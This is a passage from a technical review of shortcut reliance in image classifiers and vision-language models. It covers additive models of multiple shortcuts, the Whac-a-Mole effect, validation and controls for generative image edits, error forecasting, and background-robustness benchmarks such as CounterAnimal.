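The analysis assumes that the features vary independently within each category. Their odds therefore multiply, as they did for the cow in a field, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, learns exactly these weights from unlimited data. If the object itself points to the correct category, the classifier is right when:

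object weight + weights of aligned shortcuts − weights of misaligned shortcuts > 0

A shortcut is aligned if it points to the correct category. Suppose the object has a weight of 3, and the background and a nearby item each have a weight of 2:

| Background | Nearby item | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | right |
| misaligned | aligned | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | right |
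| aligned | misaligned | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | right |
| misaligned | misaligned | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | wrong |

When both shortcuts in a picture are aligned, changing either one alone leaves the answer right, but changing both makes it wrong. A test that makes one edit at a time and counts changed answers would therefore find no reliance on either shortcut. Measuring the sum would reveal the reliance, since each edit alone lowers it from 7 to 3.

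How much a single-edit test misses depends on the test pictures. In this example, the nearby item is misaligned in about 12% of ordinary pictures, and editing the background changes the answer in most of those. Alavi also proves that single edits can miss the reliance completely when every picture has all its shortcuts aligned.

An experiment with eight planted shortcuts showed that reliance can stay hidden in deep networks in the same way. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with added marks, such as a coloured border or a patch in the corner, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Randomising any one mark changed at most 1.3% of answers. A search based on changed answers found none of the eight shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the logits found all eight in every run.

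As with the edits made inside a generator, the larger background gaps after adversarial training have another possible explanation. The training may have reduced the weight the classifier gives the object without changing the weight it gives the background. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from Moayeri and colleagues' explanation, that the classifier gives the background more weight.

### How removing one shortcut exposes another

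In the earlier example, the two shortcuts each have a weight of 2 and the object has a weight of 1.5. If the background is misaligned but the nearby item is aligned, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5 and the answer is right. If further training then removes the classifier's reliance on the nearby item, reducing its weight to 0, the sum becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the answer is wrong.

The background has the same weight as before, but the classifier has lost the shortcut that made up for it. In tests with new backgrounds, the classifier therefore appears to rely more on the background than it did. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Under the additive rule, it occurs when the sum was positive before training but no larger than the weight of the removed shortcut.

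In the worst case, where both shortcuts are misaligned, the sum still rises from 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 to −0.5. Removing the background's weight too would raise it to 1.5. If the object's weight were 3, removing either shortcut would be enough to make the sum positive, because the object would outweigh the other shortcut.

The effect's name comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images of cars that a network must classify as urban or country by body type. In training, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of shortcuts as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the nearby object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The two separate losses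 add up to only 26.5 points, so testing each shortcut alone would have missed most of the drop.

The researchers then used group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of images with the highest error. When it had labels only for the backgrounds, the loss from misleading backgrounds fell from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels only for the objects, the loss from misleading objects almost disappeared, but the loss from misleading backgrounds more than doubled to 31.4 points. In both cases, the loss when both shortcuts were misleading fell, as the additive rule predicts for the worst case.

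Li and colleagues also report the effect on ImageNet, where they found a watermark shortcut. Many training photographs of cartons have Chinese text across the middle. Adding similar text to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and made the model much more likely to predict "carton".

However, the evidence that reducing reliance on backgrounds increases reliance on the watermark is weak. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after training with altered backgrounds, compared with 30 points without that training. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs. Across all categories, the watermark reduced accuracy slightly less after the training.

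The additive rule may also explain part of the result on ships. After training with swapped backgrounds, swapping a single part changed the classifier's answer for more ships, perhaps because the background no longer made up for the missing part.

### How well the theory matched

Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, still described the interactions between these shortcuts as unknown. Alavi tested the additive rule first in simulations and then in deep networks.

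The simulations followed the theory's assumptions, so they mainly checked the mathematics and the effect of limited data. With 100,000 training examples, the rule gave the wrong result for 0.39% of 7,680 combinations of shortcuts and training conditions, and all of these errors were near ties. The declines predicted by the Whac-a-Mole condition occurred in 98.4% of cases.

This figure fell to 35% when only half of the training examples had randomised shortcuts. A shortcut that is right in 90% of ordinary examples is still right in 70% of all examples, so its weight falls from 2.2 to about 0.85 rather than to 0. This supports the suggestion that hull randomisation failed because half of the training ships kept their own hulls.

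Alavi tested deep networks on the cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, training a ResNet-18 with every possible subset of the shortcuts randomised. With none randomised, the network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts. With all four randomised, it scored 70.9% on the worst combination. Of 512 comparisons before and after randomising one more shortcut, 72.5% showed a significant change, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Where the rule predicted a loss of support, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

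One prediction failed. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on pictures whose misleading marks the network had already learned to ignore, when it should not have changed. Most of the drop came when training removed the last shortcut. Some of the animals are hard to recognise in such small pictures, and the network had relied on the marks to classify them. The theory allows for unclear objects, but this prediction assumed that the object always indicated the correct category.

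Alavi also pasted real birds onto land or water and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 98.2% when training randomised both, but randomising only one exposed the other:

| Training | Misleading background only | Misleading watermark only | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Backgrounds randomised | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
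| Watermarks randomised | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both randomised | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The losses were much smaller than on the cats and dogs, probably because this network began with ImageNet training and could recognise most of the birds. CLIP's image encoder showed the same pattern, whether Alavi retrained all of it or trained only a new last layer.

### Where linear models stop being a guide

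The additive rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. On the bird composites, the average weights were about 4.7 for the bird, 2.2 for the background and 1.3 for the watermark. Because the bird outweighs the two shortcuts combined, the rule predicts no errors, but the ordinary network misclassified a third of the birds when both shortcuts were misleading. A bird that is small or partly hidden probably provides much less evidence than the average one. Alavi measured the effect of each shortcut separately for every picture of a cat or dog, and adding those effects predicted the accuracy for combinations of shortcuts almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

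Linear models also take the object feature as given, but a deep network has to learn it. The network trained from scratch on cats and dogs had learned the marks but hardly anything about the animals. Retraining only its last layer, with all the marks randomised, raised worst-group accuracy to just 19%. The same procedure reached 95.7% on the birds, where the network already had useful object features. The additive rule describes how a classifier weighs its features, so it can't predict which features the network will learn.

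Both theories assume that the object's features are separate from the shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always hold, since a colour can be a spurious feature of the object itself. A background can also change how a network processes the object, as may have happened in the tests with noise. Alavi's rule also assumes that shortcuts vary independently within a category, but harbours and boats tend to appear together in photographs.

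The rule also can't reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought to test. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests for known shortcuts don't show whether a model now uses the right features or has switched to unknown shortcuts. In the experiment with eight marks, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

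Training data alone can't establish which feature is the shortcut. Several rules can fit the labels equally well, as with the stars and moons, so someone has to decide which feature the labels refer to.

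## Checking that an edit changes only what it claims to change

The additive rule from Alavi assumes that an edit changes one feature and nothing else in the picture. Alavi could guarantee this in the main experiments by assembling the test pictures from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks. Most photographs can't be separated into parts this cleanly, so researchers use generative editors. These may alter the object, fail to make the requested change, leave traces of whatever they removed, or subtly redraw the whole picture. An edit can also change which answer is correct. Depending on the fault, a classifier then seems to rely on a feature more or less than it does.

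### Altered objects and missing changes

Alavi compared three editing methods on 200 pictures each from Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with watermarks, and UrbanCars. The first method was InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that redraws a whole picture to follow a written instruction. The second used the same model, then pasted the object's original pixels back. The third used Stable Diffusion to inpaint only the area outside the object's mask. Each edit was meant to give the picture a new background or a new nearby object, or to add or remove a watermark.

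A vision-language model served as the validator, accepting an edit if it answered that the main object was unchanged and the requested change was present. Alavi checked these answers against known object masks and against detectors trained to recognise the backgrounds, nearby objects and watermarks. An edit was usable if the validator accepted it, the detectors confirmed the change and the object was intact.

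| Method | Edits that altered the object | Accepted edits that altered the object | Usable edits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 75–81% | 39–81% | 4.8% |
| InstructPix2Pix, object pasted back | 0–0.5% | 0% | 28.3% |
| Inpainting outside the object's mask | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |

The 75 to 81% comes from comparing pixels, so it includes redrawn birds that a person might still assign to the same category. When two other models compared the objects' identities, they flagged about half of the redrawn ones (43 to 56%). Even so, most of InstructPix2Pix's edits are unsafe for measuring how much a classifier relies on the background. In a larger run that protected the objects, only one of 6,922 accepted edits altered the object.

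The remaining problem was that many edits didn't make the requested change. For Waterbirds pictures with inpainted backgrounds, the validator marked the change as present 92.5% of the time, but the detectors found the requested background in only 53% of the edits it accepted. Inpainting produced the requested background in 48 to 79% of cases, but the requested nearby object in only 18 to 27%. No method added or removed a watermark more than 9% of the time. The detectors also make mistakes, and may make more on generated scenery than on composites, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

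A validator is weaker still when the editor is trained to satisfy it. Alavi trained a network to produce edits that CLIP would accept. On pictures of cats and dogs, the accepted edits replaced 70 to 99% of the image with stripes and a green texture, and the animal disappeared. CLIP had to choose between "cat" and "dog", so it could still give the correct animal a probability of 53 to 60%, just above the 50% needed for acceptance. It accepted 79% of the edits that altered the cat or dog and 92% of those that altered a bird. These rates are close to the worst case, because ordinary editors aren't trained against their validators.

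### How accepted failures bias the result

In an invented example, replacing the background changes 20% of a classifier's answers when the edit works. An edit that does nothing changes no answers, and an edit that also damages the object changes 80% of them. A researcher who trusts the validator counts changed answers over 100 accepted edits:

| Edits that work | Edits that do nothing | Edits that damage the object | Answers changed |
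|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 38% |
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 20% |

Edits that fail to make the intended change halve the measured reliance in the second row, and edits that damage the object nearly double it in the third. In the last row, the figure is correct only because these two errors cancel.

Checking a sample of accepted edits by hand makes it possible to limit the error. Alavi proves a bound of this form, here without its allowance for sampling error:

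true rate of changed answers ≤ measured rate / (1 − share of accepted edits that damage the object)

With the figures in the third row, the true rate is at most 38 / 0.7, or about 54%, if none of the damaged pictures changed the answer. If all 30 did, the other 70 pictures account for only 8 changes, or about 11%. With a validator this poor, the audit gives a range of 11 to 54%, which is too wide to be much use. The formula also counts edits that do nothing as valid, so it doesn't correct the second row. Correcting that row requires a detector that confirms the change was made.

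The bound assumes that the accepted edits are representative of all the pictures. If an editor succeeds mainly on simple scenes, even a perfect audit of its successes provides little evidence about cluttered ones. A small audit also limits what can be ruled out. With 95% confidence, finding no damaged objects in a sample of 50 excludes only damage rates above 5.8%.

False accepts can do more harm in training than in testing. Alavi trained a classifier on birds with randomised backgrounds. Replacing 5% of the birds with birds of the other category, while keeping the old labels, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermarks still matched the category most of the time, so the network could use them when the birds became a less reliable cue.

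### Traces of an erased object

Erasing an object may leave its shadow or reflection behind. One test in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* asks about an erased object. A model may answer "yes" because of the shadow, and the test would then overestimate how much the model relies on the surrounding things.

Mohammad and Younis checked for traces of erased objects by running an object detector on their 100 edited photographs. It still found the erased object in 20 of them. Without those 20, the average reliance on context across 30 models fell from 0.274 to 0.228, but the models' ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97). Traces therefore distort estimates of how much a model relies on context more than they distort comparisons between models. Dropping the 20 photographs may overcorrect, because a detector can itself infer a missing object from its surroundings, so the dropped photographs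 could include some where context most strongly suggests the object.

Another test measured the effect of inpainting when it removes nothing important. Mohammad and Younis made placebo edits, in which the same kind of program redrew background patches about the size of the erased object and avoided all labelled objects. They measured how far each edit moved the log-odds of the answer "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". The placebo edits moved the log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8, about ten times as much. Starting from a probability of 50%, a shift of 0.4 gives about 60% or 40%, depending on its direction, and a shift of 3 gives about 95% or 5%.

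Erasing the object also moved the answer to an unrelated question, whether the scene was indoors, by only 0.17 to 0.26. Both results suggest that the inpainting did little general damage, but they come from two small models. A patch of plain background is also probably easier to redraw convincingly than the space behind a person or a table.

### Changes outside the mask

In Stable Diffusion and many similar editors, an encoder compresses the photograph, the diffusion model fills in the masked region of the compressed version, and a decoder converts the result back into pixels. The decoder redraws every pixel, including those outside the mask, and loses very fine detail such as the camera's noise.

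Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed that programs for spotting AI-edited pictures rely largely on this trace. They separated the trace from the new content and recorded how often one such detector labelled the pictures fake:

| Picture | New content inside the mask | Decoder redrew the rest | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | no | no | 1% |
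| Photograph encoded and decoded, with no edit | no | yes | 91% |
| Inpainted, then original content restored inside the mask | no | yes | 88% |
| Inpainted in the usual way | yes | yes | 89% |
| Inpainted, then original pixels restored outside the mask | yes | no | 11% |
| Inpainted directly in pixels | yes | no | 10% |

The detector's output depended almost entirely on whether the decoder had redrawn the rest of the picture. Encoding and decoding alone accounted for 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum. Most of the edits were small, and the median mask covered about 4% of the picture.

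An edit confined to one region of the compressed version can therefore still change the photograph outside that region. When such an editor replaces a background, it also slightly redraws the object. Copying the object's compressed values back at every denoising step doesn't prevent this, because the decoder still redraws the object at the end. Restoring the original pixels outside the edited region prevents it but adds a seam. Softening the seam left detection just as low in these tests, so the seam was not what made the edits detectable. Editors that work directly on pixels avoid the decoder.

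The trace probably matters less to a classifier that names objects than to the detectors Nebioglu and colleagues tested, which were built to find signs of editing. The reconstruction control in *LANCE* changed the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by at most 0.4 points. But the trace could still affect measures based on logits. A network trained on a mix of edited and unedited pictures could also learn the trace as a new shortcut if edited pictures are more common in some categories. The simplest precaution is to encode and decode the unedited photographs too, and use these reconstructions as the baseline.

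### Automated checks of where the picture changed

Larger changes outside the mask are easier to detect automatically. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, ask a vision-language model to explain its answer, edit the things it cites, and test whether its answer and explanation still fit the picture. Before using an edit, their program checks its location:

1. A language model reads the instruction and identifies the object to change.
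2. Other models outline that object, in the original picture or, for an added object, in the edited one. The program widens the outline slightly.
3. The program aligns the two pictures so that a small overall shift doesn't count as a change.
4. It marks every pixel where the colour or local structure has clearly changed.
5. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside have.

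An edit that fails gets one retry, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. The program discards the rest.

The limits are loose. If the outline covers a tenth of a picture with a million pixels, an edit can pass with just over 10,000 changed pixels inside the outline and almost 270,000 outside it. The steps also check only where the picture changed, so an edit meant to turn seagulls into pigeons could pass even if the editor merely blurred the seagulls.

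Two people judged whether each of 128 edits was valid. The automated check agreed with one of them on 89.8% of the edits and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. High agreement is easy to reach here because both people judged most of the edits valid. One accepted at least 100 and the other at least 112, so a check that accepted every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 88% of the time, respectively.

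Confining an edit strictly to the masked area can make a removal worse by leaving traces of the object elsewhere in the image. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) removed a television with a pink light from one scene, and the edit also removed the light's glow from the wall. The glow was outside the mask, but it would have been a trace of the television if it had stayed.

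Wen and colleagues removed objects from 307 scenes, making 1,306 edited pictures, and measured how much each removal changed the descriptions given by people and by 19 vision-language models. The models' descriptions depended more on large objects than people's did. This result might arise simply because the editor disturbs more of the surroundings when it removes a large object, so the researchers measured how similar the original and edited pictures were outside the mask. This similarity was only weakly related to the object's size (a correlation of −0.166), and its relation to the change in descriptions was about the same for models as for people. Changes outside the mask are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between models and people.

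### Repeating a study with another editor

An inpainting program fills a gap with whatever its training makes likely, so an experiment's result may depend on the program used. Wen and colleagues used Nano Banana 2, a recent diffusion model, for the main study. They then remade all 1,306 pictures with MAT, an older GAN-based program that leaves more visible flaws, and tested all 19 models again.

The main findings held. In the original study, people agreed with each other on a scene's most important object 73% of the time, while the models matched people's choice 57 to 65% of the time. With MAT's pictures, a significant gap remained, and the models still depended more than people did on an object's size. The two programs have very different architectures and training, so a fault peculiar to either one probably doesn't explain the results. But both used the same masks, so the second run can't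 rule out errors in the outlines. Wen and colleagues also describe repeating the test only with the models, not with people.

Ding and colleagues changed both the editor and the language model that chose the edits and graded the answers. The table gives the consistency score for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language model that chose edits and graded answers | Gemini's image editor | FLUX.2 |
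|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Switching the editor changed the score by 0.01, and switching the language model changed it by 0.06 to 0.08. Five runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the two editors are indistinguishable here. A study that repeats its edits but keeps the same automated grader may therefore not test the larger source of variation.

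### When the correct answer changes

Some edits make the intended change but also change the correct label. In one of Alavi's tests, a classifier identified blond hair in photographs of faces, and an editor tried to change the person's gender. In 11 of 33 accepted edits, the checking models judged that the hair colour or the person's identity had also changed. If the hair colour had changed, a new answer from the classifier could be correct. Alavi's procedure rejected this type of edit, even though gender was the known shortcut in the dataset. The audit therefore avoided a misleading result but missed a real dependence on gender.

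The most direct check is to ask people what the edited picture shows, as Dunn and colleagues did for their coarse edits. The wording of the question matters. Wen and colleagues asked two people whether the object was gone from each edited scene, and reviewed any picture that either person rejected. Because they asked only about the object, a picture could pass even if something else had changed.

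The choice of pictures to relabel also affects the measured error rate. Mohammad and Younis audited 837 questions, mostly about unedited photographs, that nearly all of their models had answered against the label. Another AI model classified 722 of the labels as wrong and 107 as unclear, and a person who checked a sample confirmed most of the errors. On one set of questions, removing the flagged items lowered a model's error rate from 31.2% to 21.4%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because the audit covered mainly questions that the models had apparently got wrong and would rarely catch a wrong label that matched their answers. Among randomly chosen questions, only 6 of 218 labels were wrong.

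### What each control removes

No single control covers all of these faults. The four most common ones compare as follows:

| Control | What it accounts for | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a part from an object of the same category | seams, stretched parts, new colours and the loss of the object's own details | clashes that occur only between parts of different categories |
| Replace the background with another of the same type | rough outlines, the loss of the original scene and the general effect of a large change | seams or lighting that look worse on a different type of background |
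| Paste the object back into its own picture | errors in cutting out and pasting | every fault that depends on the new background |
| Have people relabel the edited pictures | objects that have changed category or become unrecognisable | damage that affects a classifier but not a person |

The first three controls estimate the damage from editing so that a researcher can subtract it or exclude classifiers that are too sensitive to it. Relabelling instead removes individual pictures. Researchers can therefore use it alongside *HullProbe*'s swaps between ships of the same type and Li's compositing check, neither of which replaces it.

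A control that changes too little can make a harmless edit look important. Alavi tested suspected shortcuts on the pictures a classifier was most and least sure of. Almost any large change makes extreme scores less extreme, so a new background would tend to lower the high scores and raise the low ones whether or not the type of background mattered. Alavi's original controls, slight changes in brightness and slight blurring, were too small to reveal this. Compared with these controls, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, appeared to show that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

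Same-type replacements were a much better control. On Waterbirds, replacing the background with one of the other type lowered the classifier's high scores by 8.6 to 9.1 logits, while using another background of the same type lowered them by 1.6 to 2.3. When Alavi added same-type replacements to the controls, all 34 real effects from the first round of tests remained. A new set of 64 placebo tests produced no false findings, compared with 14 under the original controls. Alavi chose this control after seeing the first results, so the control still needs a test planned in advance.

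A control can also change too much. In the generated edits of UrbanCars, the control repainted the background from a description of what was already there. This was meant to preserve the scene's content, but it changed the object near the car in about 68% of pictures, nearly as often as the test edits did (69 to 73%). Subtracting the control would therefore hide almost all of a classifier's reliance on that object.

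## Whether edit tests predict errors on unedited photographs

A control edit makes a test's results on edited pictures more reliable, but people mostly use classifiers on ordinary photographs. A classifier that fails when someone erases the grass around a cow might still recognize cows in unedited photographs. Researchers have therefore used edits to predict errors on unedited photographs, and have also collected photographs in which the context is already unusual.

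### Forecasting errors from reliance

In October 2026, Mohammad and Younis published Shift-Reliance Alignment, a method for choosing a vision-language model for a new set of photographs without running any of the candidates on it. The models answer yes or no when asked whether an object is present. A cue, such as the scene or a written word, misleads on a question if it suggests the wrong answer. The forecast is:

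predicted error = source error + sum over cues of (reliance × share of new questions on which the cue misleads)

Source error is the model's error on 200 questions with no misleading cues. Half are about objects present in unedited COCO photographs, and half are about absent objects unrelated to the scene. The researchers use 100 edited COCO photographs to measure how much the model relies on the scene and on text. For the scene, they erase an object, leave the objects that usually appear with it, and use the control question described earlier. For text, they measure the model's error when pasted words suggest the wrong answer, and subtract its error when the pasted words agree with the picture.

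A separate program, the detector, estimates how often each cue misleads in the new photographs. The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers measure its error rates on 650 to 1,200 labelled questions and correct its count:

share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector catches 70% of misleading questions, wrongly flags 10% of the others and flags 40% of all questions, the estimated share of misleading questions is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.5.

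In an invented example, a building inspector wants a model that checks photographs for safety equipment. Model A has a source error of 6% and a reliance on the scene of 0.40. Model B has a source error of 12% and a reliance of 0.20.

| Share of misleading questions | Predicted error, A | Predicted error, B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12% | A |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | A |
| 0.3 | 18% | 18% | tie |
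| 0.8 | 38% | 28% | B |

A test with ordinary questions always favours A, but A is the wrong choice if more than 30% of the inspector's questions are about missing equipment that the scene suggests should be there.

The forecast assumes that a misleading cue lowers accuracy as much in an unedited photograph as in an edited one. It also assumes that the combined effect of several cues equals the sum of their separate effects, which is only roughly true. In 36% of the Waterbirds tests that combined cues, accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points less than that sum.

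### Stickers and missing objects

The clearest result concerns text. The SCAM collection has 1,162 photographs of objects with a real sticker or sign that names something else, and a copy of each without the label. Mohammad and Younis pasted similar labels onto their COCO photographs and ranked 30 models by how much the labels misled them. This ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with a ranking by how much the real labels misled them, where 1 would mean an identical order. For nine models not used to design the method, the correlation was 0.93. That figure is uncertain because nine models is a small sample (the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.00), and six of the nine share an architecture, so their results are not independent.

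For scene context, the unedited test had 558 questions about objects that were typical of a COCO scene but absent from it. Across 18 models, reliance on context, measured by erasing objects, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the models reported the absent objects. Controlling for some models' tendency to answer "yes" too readily to any question left the correlation at 0.77. Excluding the 20 edited photographs that still showed traces of the erased object raised it to 0.89, so flawed edits don't explain the result. The evidence is less independent than for the stickers, because the researchers developed the method on these 18 models and both sets of photographs come from COCO.

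Reliance predicted errors less well on DASH-B, a set of web photographs selected because they make models report absent objects. Across 30 models, errors had a correlation of 0.59 with reliance and 0.70 with the tendency to answer "yes". Among the nine new models, reliance no longer predicted errors once the researchers held that tendency fixed (−0.03).

Reliance on one cue is also a poor predictor of reliance on another. Across the 18 models, reliance on text and reliance on the scene had a correlation of −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Reliance on pasted sentences that deny a visible object had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of the stickers, which name an absent object. Reliance measured with yes/no questions did not predict reliance when the models had to name the object themselves (−0.02). An edit test therefore has to imitate the particular cue and task that the forecast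 is about.

### Choosing a model in advance

Mohammad and Younis also registered predictions before downloading the test photographs. They compared 21 candidate models on eight test sets, drawn from Objects365 and OpenImages, in which 80% of the questions were misleading. Someone choosing by source error alone would select InternVL3-14B, while someone using the forecast would select Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all eight sets. Using the forecast lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%, a reduction of 11.6 points (95% interval 9.7 to 13.6).

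This is good evidence that Qwen suits those photographs better, but weaker evidence for the formula, because all eight sets repeat the same choice between the same two models. Picking the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, an older test of whether models report absent objects, is simpler and leads to the same choice. The order of all 21 models is more informative. It correlated positively with the forecast in every set, though the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.75.

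On six new sets from COCO, the researchers again predicted a reduction, but the two models tied, at 6.4% for Qwen and 6.6% for InternVL. Qwen's reliance on the scene was 0.21 lower than InternVL's and its source error about 6 points higher, much like model B compared with model A. With 80% of questions misleading, the predicted advantage for Qwen was 0.8 × 21 − 6, or about 11 points, and its actual advantage on the other two collections was about 12. On COCO, however, Qwen's error rate was only 3 to 5 points lower than InternVL's on misleading questions, and 15 to 18 points higher on objects that were present. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these differences amount to a gain of 2.4 to 4 points and a loss of 3 to 3.6, which roughly cancel.

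COCO's misleading questions were easy. About 70% of them were answered correctly by all 21 models, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The forecast average error on the new COCO sets was 35%, but the actual figure was 7.7%. This is surprising, because the edited photographs also came from COCO. Perhaps a kitchen whose refrigerator has been erased suggests a refrigerator more strongly than a kitchen that never had one. The models may also have seen COCO's photographs in training, but Mohammad and Younis have not tested whether that made the questions easier. Edit tests can rank models roughly correctly and still badly misjudge how much they rely on context in unedited photographs.

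The forecast is also less useful when cues rarely mislead. Only 6.7% of the questions that people had written themselves about COCO objects were misleading. On 32 test sets about randomly chosen objects, with 30 candidate models, the model selected using the method was on average 3.8 points worse than the best model. The model selected by source error alone was on average 1.7 points worse than the best.

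### Real animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided editing altogether. They built CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs of animals against easy and hard backgrounds, as follows:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
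2. They removed photographs with a wrong label, missing pixels, several kinds of object, or an animal that was small or mostly hidden.
3. They labelled each background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

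This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.9% on grass. Its average gap between easy and hard photographs was 30.2 points, compared with 6.6 to 24.2 points for other CLIP models and 7.7 to 20.3 for 15 networks trained on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP models to these backgrounds. But a more accurate network usually has a smaller gap, so it helps to compare networks with about the same accuracy on the easy photographs:

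| Network | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

In these pairs, the CLIP model's gap is only about 2 to 4 points larger, a difference that could come from how the researchers chose the photographs. They also made a version called CounterAnimal-I, with backgrounds selected for ImageNet networks instead. On that version, the gap rose from 15.4 to 27.7 points for ResNet-50 and from 10.0 to 18.4 for ViT-B/16. The original set captures backgrounds that mislead CLIP, as Wang and colleagues intended, so it is a poor basis for deciding which kind of network relies more on backgrounds in general.

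Selecting photographs by a model's errors also exaggerates that model's gap, since some of the errors are due to chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is partly fitted to the prompt they used, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they averaged over 80 descriptions, the gap for the model used to select the photographs fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. For one animal, a related CLIP model was 9.3 points more accurate on the "hard" photographs than on the "easy" ones. Wang and colleagues tested on the photographs they had selected, whereas Li guarded against this problem by retesting the hardest pairing on new photographs.

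An animal's "easy" background is not always its more common one in the training images, either. Wang and colleagues used a search tool to count how often each animal appeared on each background in those images. The easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals. The exceptions included the arctic fox, which had 23 pictures on snow (easy) and 26 on grass (hard).

### Are the hard photographs simply harder?

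In real photographs, other things change along with the background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched and may be partly behind branches. The selecting model recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees, but the photographs can't show how much of that difference comes from the tree.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each photograph, then cropped the picture to the animal and made the rest grey. If the background caused the whole gap, models should then have classified the two groups about equally well. For one CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The researchers conclude that the hard photographs may be harder by about 8 to 10 points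 for other reasons, and that the background may not be the main cause of the gap.

The 8.5 points are only a rough estimate of the effect of those other reasons. With a weaker segmentation program the gap was 12.7 points, so it depends on the quality of the outlines, and better ones might lower it further. Cropping also enlarges distant animals, so it removes some of the difference in distance as well as the background. The researchers chose the outline that gave the correct label the highest probability, which isn't possible in ordinary use, but a method that didn't use the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. For AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a mask as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

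The 8.5 points cannot be subtracted from every network's gap. The strongest CLIP model in Wang and colleagues' tests had a total gap of only 6.6 points with the backgrounds in place, so photographs that are hard for one network may be less hard for another.

Changing the task can better separate the two explanations. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which tests whether training on synthetic images makes a network ignore real backgrounds, uses pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. In training, each animal appears on only one background, and most of the test photographs swap the two backgrounds. If the swapped photographs were merely harder, accuracy on them would fall towards the 50% expected from guessing. If the classifier had learned the backgrounds, accuracy would fall below 50%, because the background would match the other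 animal. Accuracy could also fall below 50% if the classifier had learned a pose that goes with the background.

### Edited and natural photographs compared

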